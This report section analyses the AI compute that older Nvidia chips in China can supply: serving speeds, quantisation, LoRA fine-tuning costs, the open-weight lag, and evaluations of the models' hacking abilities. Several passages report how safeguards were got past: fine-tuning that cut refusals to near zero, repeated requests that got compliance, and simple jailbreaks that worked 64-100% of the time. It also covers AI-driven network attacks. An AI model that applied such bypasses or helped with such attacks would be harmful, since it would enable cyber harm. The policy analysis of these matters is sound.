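LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how a team that included engineers from Ant Group ran V4-Pro on H20s. With the model spread over two servers, speculative decoding raised the speed of a single request from about 38 tokens per second to between 150 and 174. On one server, the speed ranged from 183 to 271 tokens per second, depending on the length of the prompt.

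The best reported result for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 384 tokens per second, only 1.4 times as fast. The B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic rate in the formats used, but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. For one user with one conversation, then, the H20 is still a fast chip for a frontier-size model. (The H20s in this test were a later version with 141 GB of memory and about 20% more bandwidth than the usual one.)

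### Serving many requests together

A server handling one request at a time leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, so operators process requests in batches, using each reading of the weights for the whole batch. Batching slows each request a little but raises total output a lot. LMSYS measured this effect for V4-Pro on sixteen 141 GB H20s, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second for each request |
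|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 4 | 237 | 59 |
| 8 | 397 | 50 |
| 16 | 584 | 37 |
| 32 | 760 | 24 |

Processing 32 requests at once instead of one raised total output tenfold but cut the speed of each request by about two thirds, to 24 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people can read. The gains shrink with larger batches as the requests use more experts and the H20's slow arithmetic becomes a bottleneck.

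Memory limits the batch size too, especially for long texts. On the same 16 chips, each chip had room for only two million-token requests. Spreading the model over 32 chips freed enough memory on each chip for four.

### Measured results on H20s and A100s

The most thorough study of the ordinary 96 GB H20 comes from Ant Group, which uses these chips for its own services. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each server running DeepSeek-R1 could process 16,500 prompt tokens per second or generate 5,700 output tokens per second. Single servers processed the prompts, and separate pairs of servers generated the answers.

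Ant offers three levels of service with the same chips. On the cheapest, each chip handles 48 requests at once and produces 714 tokens per second, so each user gets about 15 tokens per second. On the fastest, each chip handles 12 requests and produces 423 tokens per second, so each user gets about 35.

The table compares the main results per eight chips. The last row is for a newer chip and comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025).

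| Model and format | Chips | Output tokens per second per eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | H20 (96 GB) | 5,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | H20 | 865 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly 4-bit | H20 (141 GB) | 4,670 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BF16 | A100 | 840 |
| DeepSeek-R1, INT8 | A100 | 1,260 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mostly 4-bit | Blackwell (GB200) | 107,000 |

The vendor measured 865 tokens per second with 64 requests running at once. With the same number of requests, Ant got about 2,200 tokens per second from a server, 2.6 times as much, but its figure excludes the time spent processing prompts. An owner who installs standard software should expect a result closer to the vendor's than to Ant's best.

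The A100 results come from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. DeepSeek published R1's weights in FP8, which A100s cannot use in calculations. Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* describes how the company's engineers converted the weights to BF16 and then tried two methods of converting them to INT8. The first scales the weights in blocks of 128 × 128, as DeepSeek did in training, but requires more conversions during each multiplication. The second uses one scale factor per column, which is faster but more sensitive to unusually large weights.

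In BF16, one copy of R1 occupied 32 A100s and generated 3,342 tokens per second. In INT8, the same 32 chips held two copies, which together generated 5,036 tokens per second with the column method, 50% more than in BF16, according to Meituan's *DeepSeek-R1-Channel-INT8*. The block method was 33% faster than BF16. These tests date from the first weeks after R1's release, so later software would probably do better. Still, a server of A100s generated less than a quarter as much text as one of Ant's well-tuned H20 servers.

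The H100 is the best available guide to the H800's performance, since the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 under the same conditions, although the H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory. The tests used different software, but much of the gap is probably because R1 fits in one H200 server but needs two H100 servers, which have to exchange data over slower links. An H800 owner would probably do best to store the weights in 4 bits, so that the model fits in one server.

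A commercial service would still prefer new chips, because one Blackwell chip in the GB200 test generated 19 times as much text as one of Ant's H20 chips, and more than two of Ant's H20 servers combined. The GB200 test used prompts half as long as Ant's and 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 lacks, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap.

### What quantisation costs in quality

Meituan found no loss of accuracy from running R1 in INT8 instead of BF16. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, R1 scored 95.5% in BF16 and 95.6% in INT8, and its MMLU score rose from 87.1% to 87.2%. Red Hat (2025) found that smaller models distilled from R1 still scored competitively on reasoning tests after quantisation.

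Four-bit weights are a harder test. The V4-Pro system on H20s stored the experts in a 4-bit format and scored 95.5% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, just above the team's 95% minimum. Chance alone can move such a score by more than a point in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy. GSM8K is also very easy for current models. Small errors might do more harm when an agent works for hours, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and none of these tests measured that effect.

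The question is becoming less important because developers now release models in 4-bit formats themselves. DeepSeek published V4-Pro with both 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3's weights as MXFP4, a format with 4-bit values and a shared scale factor for each small group. A user who runs such a model at 4 bits is running the version its developer intended. A100s and H20s can also run that version, using the weight conversion described earlier.

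Smaller weights also leave more memory for text. On two H20 servers, storing V4-Pro's experts in 4 bits instead of 8 left room for 4.5 times as many tokens.

### How many copies the stock could run

The 1,495,000 H20s that Nvidia sold would fill about 187,000 eight-chip servers. If 83% to 94% of the chips still work, as the failure rates used earlier imply, and technicians regroup the working chips, they would fill between 154,000 and 175,000. The A100s, A800s and H800s would fill another 54,000. The table uses the number of chips delivered, with no deduction for failures, and assumes 4-bit weights.

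| Model | Servers per copy | Copies on H20s | Copies on A100s, A800s and H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 1 | 187,000 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 2 | 93,000 | 27,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | 3 | 62,000 | 18,000 |

The figures in the last column are too high, because some A100s have only 40 GB of memory and K2 barely fits on eight of those with more. The chips also belong to many owners, who mostly use them for other things. But a tiny part of this stock would be enough to do a great deal with a model, since each copy can serve hundreds of requests at once.

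In LMSYS's tests, one 141 GB H20 could handle 16 V4-Pro requests of 256,000 tokens each, at about 29 tokens per second per request. A team of 10,000 AI agents, each working from notes, code and documents of that length, would therefore need 625 such chips to generate its text. A 96 GB chip has room for perhaps half as many requests, which doubles the number to 1,250. Ant uses as many servers to process prompts as to generate answers, and the same split here would double the number again to 2,500, less than 0.2% of the H20s sold. The real number might be lower, because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. It would be higher for K3.1 Pro, which uses about twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, but probably still well under 1% of the H20s sold.

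If half of all the H20 servers ran R1 at Ant's best rate, they would generate about 530 million tokens per second. That is roughly 33,000 tokens a day for every person in China, which is enough for a large national chatbot service but not for everyone to have several agents working all day.

Models that reason at length use up this capacity faster. At 5,700 tokens per second, a server produces about 490 million tokens a day, enough for 490,000 answers of 1,000 tokens or 4,900 answers of 100,000 tokens. At 15 tokens per second, a user waits almost two hours for a 100,000-token answer. A server that handles only that request reaches 271 tokens per second and finishes in six minutes.

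*The Closing Window* argues that if a model becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of reasoning, only large clusters could run it that way. The figures above suggest that the amount would have to be many billions of tokens to rule out small owners. A single H20 server can generate 15 billion tokens in a month, so its owner could give a few hard problems thousands of long attempts each. The owner could not offer the same amount of reasoning to a million customers.

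### How fast the cost is falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then used a linear regression to relate the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date. At a constant score, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for the models with the best combination of price and score.

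The decline in cost varied a lot with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, the study had just 21 data points, which were consistent with no progress.

An owner of older chips gets only part of the benefit, because some of the fall in prices came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can offer them, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year. At that rate, a server that can do 1,000 tasks a day at a given quality could do 3,000 a day after one year and 9,000 after two, with the same chips.

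In 2026 tests on the H20, an older chip, V4-Pro produced 320 tokens per second per chip at launch settings, with 32 requests on each chip. After the team rewrote the software, stored the experts in 4 bits and improved the speculative decoding, it produced 703, a 2.2-fold gain within five months of the model's release.

V4-Pro came out 15 months after R1 and is much more capable. When each user gets about 35 tokens per second, an H20 generates 423 tokens per second with R1 and 584 with V4-Pro, even though V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters. The V4-Pro test used the 141 GB version of the chip, which helped, but that version has only about 20% more bandwidth. A chip that Nvidia stopped selling freely in April 2025 can therefore run a better model, and run it faster, than it could when it was new.

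Total spending does not necessarily fall, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark on current models stayed flat or rose, because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. An owner with a fixed number of chips can likewise either do the same tasks as before with less computing or do harder tasks with about the same amount.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

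All of this depends on which model weights other people publish. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

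Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, at the start of September. By 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a stronger open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Delays for earlier releases fall in a similar range: 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

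Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its capability index, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. At any given time, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones could.

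Benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because some developers tune their models to public tests or train on text that contains the answers. Rankings based on real use also suggest that benchmarks overstate these models' abilities. On Agent Arena, which scores models by how well they carry out users' tasks, the top open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, ranked only 13th overall, as 问舟 reports.

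Three to ten months is therefore a better working estimate of the delay than Raschka's 64 days alone. That delay starts when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An owner of 24 H20s thus trails the most capable model in existence by the delay plus however many months a company keeps its best model private.

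## Fine-tuning open-weight models on older chips

Fine-tuning can change the abilities an open-weight model was released with. The main obstacle to fine-tuning on older chips is usually memory rather than processing speed, because training stores much more than the model's weights in the chips' memory.

### Memory for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. With the usual method, called Adam, the chips hold five numbers for each one:

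| Number | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in BF16 | 2 |
| The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the latest correction | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three are the optimiser state. The precise copy is needed because individual corrections are tiny. Neighbouring BF16 values just above 1.0 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase a correction of 0.0001. Adam uses the two averages to set the size of each step.

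Fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter takes eight times as much memory as inference in BF16 and 32 times as much as inference at 4 bits. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so fine-tuning it takes 16.6 TB, the memory of 208 A100s, not counting space for the text it is learning from. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) gives a practical minimum of 288 A100s for reinforcement learning on K2's reasoning version, with 256 for training and 32 for generating text. China's legal stock of A100s is enough for nearly 700 such clusters.

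The open-source training program verl has a standard set-up for DeepSeek-V3 that runs on 512 H20s. An owner with fewer chips can move the optimiser state to the servers' ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. *Training DeepSeek 671b*, a verl guide, says that training this way takes at least 96 H20s, plus 1.6 TB of ordinary memory in each server. It also warns that verl's ready-made software does not support A100s, so A100 owners may have to rebuild part of it.

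### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a table of weights *W*, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *γBA*,

where *γ* is a constant and *B* and *A* are two thin tables. If *W* has *N* rows and *N* columns, *B* has *N* rows and *R* columns, and *A* has *R* rows and *N* columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so software can add the two. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. The number *R* is the adapter's rank.

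An 8,192 × 8,192 table has 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.39% of the number in the table. Only these numbers need gradients and optimiser state, so the table and its adapter take up about 138 MB in training, compared with 1,074 MB for full fine-tuning.

LoRA also needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning uses each table three times per token, for a total of 3*N*² multiplications: to make the prediction, to carry the error back through the model, and to work out the table's own correction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* shows that LoRA skips the third step and adds 6*NR* multiplications for the adapter. In the example, LoRA's total of 2*N*² + 6*NR* is 67% of the total for full fine-tuning.

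### Storing the original weights in four bits

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the memory. QLoRA, the quantised form of LoRA, stores them in about 4 bits each and keeps the adapter in 16 bits or more. It works on A100s too, because software can convert the frozen weights to 16 bits before using them.

*Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes how Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI models, taught a 744-billion-parameter Chinese model to play *Super Mario Bros.* The company trained an adapter on one server of eight B200s and generated the gameplay on a second. At first the weights took up 110 GB per chip, twice the expected amount, because Nvidia's software kept a second copy to speed up corrections. Removing that copy cut this to 56 GB. In ordinary supervised training on a shortened version of the model, 4-bit weights gave almost the same error as BF16.

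The next table gives the smallest number of 80 GB A100s that can hold each of two large models with each method. Jiang puts a rank-32 adapter for K2 at 32 billion parameters, about 3% of the model. The table assumes the same share for Kimi K3.1 Pro and leaves out working memory.

| Method | Kimi K2: memory | Kimi K2: A100s | Kimi K3.1 Pro: memory | Kimi K3.1 Pro: A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.6 TB | 208 | 44.8 TB | 560 |
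| LoRA, BF16 weights | 2.6 TB | 33 | 7.0 TB | 88 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit weights | 1.1 TB | 14 | 2.9 TB | 37 |

Jiang's 256 training chips had about a quarter more memory than the minimum needed. With the same margin, QLoRA would take three A100 servers for K2 and six for K3.1 Pro, twice as many as it takes to run that model. Lowering the rank to 8 would save more memory by shrinking K2's adapter and its training state from 512 GB to 128 GB.

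Reported set-ups are in the same range. According to verl's project page, Mind Lab used LoRA for reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model with 64 H800s in December 2025. HPC-AI, which sells computing power, fine-tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models with LoRA on 24 H100s. Both chips have as much memory as an A100, so similar numbers of A100s could do the same work but would take about three times as long. *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, from xyzlabs, reports a claim that one server of eight B200s is enough. Such a server has about as much memory as 20 A100s.

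Fine-tuning K2 with LoRA on a modest 100 million tokens would take three A100 servers under five hours, even at a poor 10% utilisation. LoRA takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so the full run takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Why reinforcement learning suits the H20

Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, because the model writes several attempts at every task, and a long chain of reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Training on the finished attempts is much quicker.

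*RollPacker* (2025) timed these steps for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s. Generation took about 70% of the time and training took 21% to 23%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. It took over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Part of the generation time was wasted because chips that had finished short answers sat idle until the longest one was done.

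Generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where the H20 is strong. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of generation and training on the H20, rented at $1.85 an hour, and the H800, rented at $5.28. The H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar, while the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many. Per chip, the H20 generated text about 95% as fast as the H800 but trained only a ninth as fast.

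Yan and colleagues found that a cluster of 24 H800s and 24 H20s ran 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as either 32 H800s or 88 H20s, for about the same total rent. The mixed cluster used the H20s for generation and the H800s for training. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the gain may differ for larger ones. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) also keeps training on H800s, but spreads generation over H800s and two weaker types of accelerator in separate clusters.

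LoRA makes this division of labour easier because the training chips need to send only the adapter to the generating chips after each update. For K2 at rank 32, the adapter is 64 GB, compared with about 2 TB for the whole model in BF16. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send the adapter in five seconds and the whole model in nearly three minutes.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test of this method on K3's 4-bit weights. In 12 hours on 64 Blackwell chips, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Much weaker models had scored above 43.3% long before, so the run probably recovered ability that K3 already had but could not show under the test's conditions.

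### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines, an American company that sells fine-tuning as a service, trained Llama and Qwen models of various sizes with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when the adapters were applied to all layers. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapters could store. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

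The result for reinforcement learning makes sense because a score contains little information. An attempt marked only right or wrong supplies at most one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for that 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines predicted, but did not test, that a small adapter could also hold the information from the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

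Supervised examples contain roughly one bit of information per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. At those rates, a 32-billion-parameter adapter for K2 could store the information in about 64 billion tokens. The two-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so the practical limit is lower, but few people have a specialised dataset anywhere near 64 billion tokens.

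*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds LoRA competitive in reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on a set of competition problems, using 34% of the GPU memory. But it also cites a 13% shortfall for LoRA after large-scale supervised training, which is consistent with the limit on how much an adapter can store.

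LoRA also needs carefully chosen settings, especially the learning rate, which scales each correction. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs of each. The first comparison was inconclusive. With a better rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, a difference too small to matter. Some older findings that LoRA was worse may therefore reflect poor settings.

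Changing less of the model can even help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models adapted with LoRA forget less of their earlier training. For most kinds of fine-tuning, an owner with a few dozen A100s probably loses little by using LoRA.

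### What fine-tuning did to OpenAI's open-weight model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

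The safeguards were the easy part. Further training brought refusals of harmful requests close to 0%, with little effect on general ability.

The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused requests and partly because it had become better at using a web browser. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four main tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek-R1 model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training on examples made for that purpose.

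The researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, but its hacking hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints it solved none of the exercises on simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and trouble using tools, which OpenAI's earlier training had already tried to correct.

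OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the team used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and published the study's weaknesses, including the small amount of expert data. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so its comparison with them understates what they could do.

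At $2 per H800-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would provide that many in ten days. Three servers of A100s would take over seven years to do the same computation, so someone with only a few servers can adapt a large model but cannot repeat training on that scale.

The findings also depend on the starting model. K3.1 Pro is far more capable than gpt-oss-120b, so the same fine-tuning would start from a higher level. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if capabilities kept rising.

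### Evaluations of the models of 2026

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary where a model's safeguards are already weak. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber work (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that placed GLM-5.2, the model that Patronus AI adapted, only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

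For such models, the chips needed to run them are a better guide to the hardware barrier than the chips needed to alter them.

### Where data and skill matter more than chips

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are the same and training has nothing to reinforce. With 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success on about 15% of tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁶). At a success rate of 0.01%, that falls to 0.16% of tasks. OpenAI's model did even worse on the simulated networks, where it never succeeded without help.

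Knowledge a model lacks has to come from new text or from a stronger model, as in distillation. For specialised subjects, experts may have to write or check the material. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

Training a very large model also takes considerable skill, and a team without it could get nothing useful from many more chips than the 16 that Patronus AI had. Patronus AI spent much of its effort fixing faults in memory use, loading and serving. One fault silently erased the adapter at the first update. After the engineers fixed that, the model's score repeatedly rose and then collapsed to a constant value, and the usual remedies did not help.

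### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Since an owner can easily undo a model's refusals, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. A filter removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered one and did about as well on general tests, but they did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology.

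The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models largely resisted both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, consistently failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two H200s, or roughly $100 of computing. One server of eight A100s could do the same arithmetic in about 14 hours. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could train the model much further, although more chips help only if there is more relevant text to learn from. The experiment used small models, so it does not show how well a trillion-parameter model would resist.

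A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, so an owner could supply the missing facts as documents. Adding another safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents can also read them without the model, so the model adds less help.

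Removing only some biology data from a model's training set may do little to limit its biology ability. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a closed model whose biology data had not been reduced this way and found no clear difference.

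Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on general programming skill that developers want to keep. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

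Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it is not a filtered model trained from scratch. If Moonshot filtered only the post-training data, K3.1 Pro still contains whatever K3 had learned about hacking. K3's weights have been public since July, so a chip owner who wants the unfiltered model can fine-tune K3 instead.

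## Dangerous capabilities within reach of this hardware

Governments and AI developers worry most about three abilities: breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons, and doing AI research with little human involvement. The public evidence on hacking is much better than on the other two.

### Hacking ability in open-weight models

To measure the effect of filtering hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, Moonshot trained one version with the material and one without, then gave both an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another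 open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a hacker could get back about half of what Moonshot removed by downloading that model instead.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the extra post-training that separates K3.1 Pro from K3 included substantially more reinforcement learning. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) improved its GLM series in a similar way. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a version of GLM-5.2 with extensive post-training, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on one hacking test.

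These gains make it look less reassuring that OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment hardly improved gpt-oss-120b's hacking. Moonshot and Zhipu started from stronger models and got large gains without a new pre-training run. The main unknown is how much compute their post-training took. Much of it would have gone to generating attempts at tasks, which H20s do well.

### What government evaluators found

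The British and American institutes that evaluated K3 in July used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is told about a flaw and gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking full control of the program. K3 never took full control, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

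The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average with their safeguards switched off.

| Model | ExploitBench | Average step reached on The Last Ones | Older chips needed to run it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 24% | 11 | 8 |
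| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32% | 17 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 54.4% | Not available | 8 |

The GLM-5.3 score comes from ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), so the test conditions may have differed from those the governments used. The article also reports that Zhipu and several security firms used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects.

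K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in that it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route the designers had deliberately left open.

American closed models have since passed a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, in every completed run, broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This network had no human defenders either, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. OpenAI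 had also disabled the safeguards that the public version has.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If the lag holds, somebody will publish an open-weight model that roughly matches the Astra models' hacking ability around mid-2027. It might be larger than today's open-weight models, but even a model with 10 trillion parameters would need only about nine H20 servers to run at 4 bits per parameter.

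### How many chips a hacker needs

At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 415 GB, including the usual allowance for overhead. They fit on one server of eight A100s, with over 160 GB left for text. If V4.1-Flash is about the same size as the original V4-Flash, a workstation with two H20s can run it.

The evaluators allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. K3 uses about twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If it therefore runs at half of V4-Pro's measured speed per chip, 24 H20s could generate 100 million tokens in roughly four hours. This assumes the owner runs many attempts at once. The estimate is also rough because agents reread much more text than they write.

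Renting is cheaper still. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. V4-Pro did considerably worse on the test, but at that price an attacker could afford many failed attempts. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the institute's testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

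GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result agrees with the government tests of other Chinese models.

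Training such a model from scratch takes far more chips, though still a small part of the stock. Zhipu reported that GLM-5, the first model in this series, uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That training required about 6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 28.5 × 10¹² ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than 2,048 H800s can do in 100 days. If GLM-5.3 has the same base, the stock is large enough to repeat its pre-training dozens of times.

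Few attackers have a reason to do this when they can download the result.

### Attacks on real networks

Criminals are already using such models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a 24 November post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September. The attackers take programs that security testers use to direct AI agents and connect them to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers offer access to commercial models without the developers' permission.

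One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The NCSC finds that such programs search faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

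In its post, the NCSC does not report what share of attacks involve open-weight models or where those models run. An attacker with a stolen account at an AI company needs no chips of their own. Public reports therefore cannot show how many attacks depend on hardware that an export rule could have covered, and the number that depend on old A100s or H20s may be very small.

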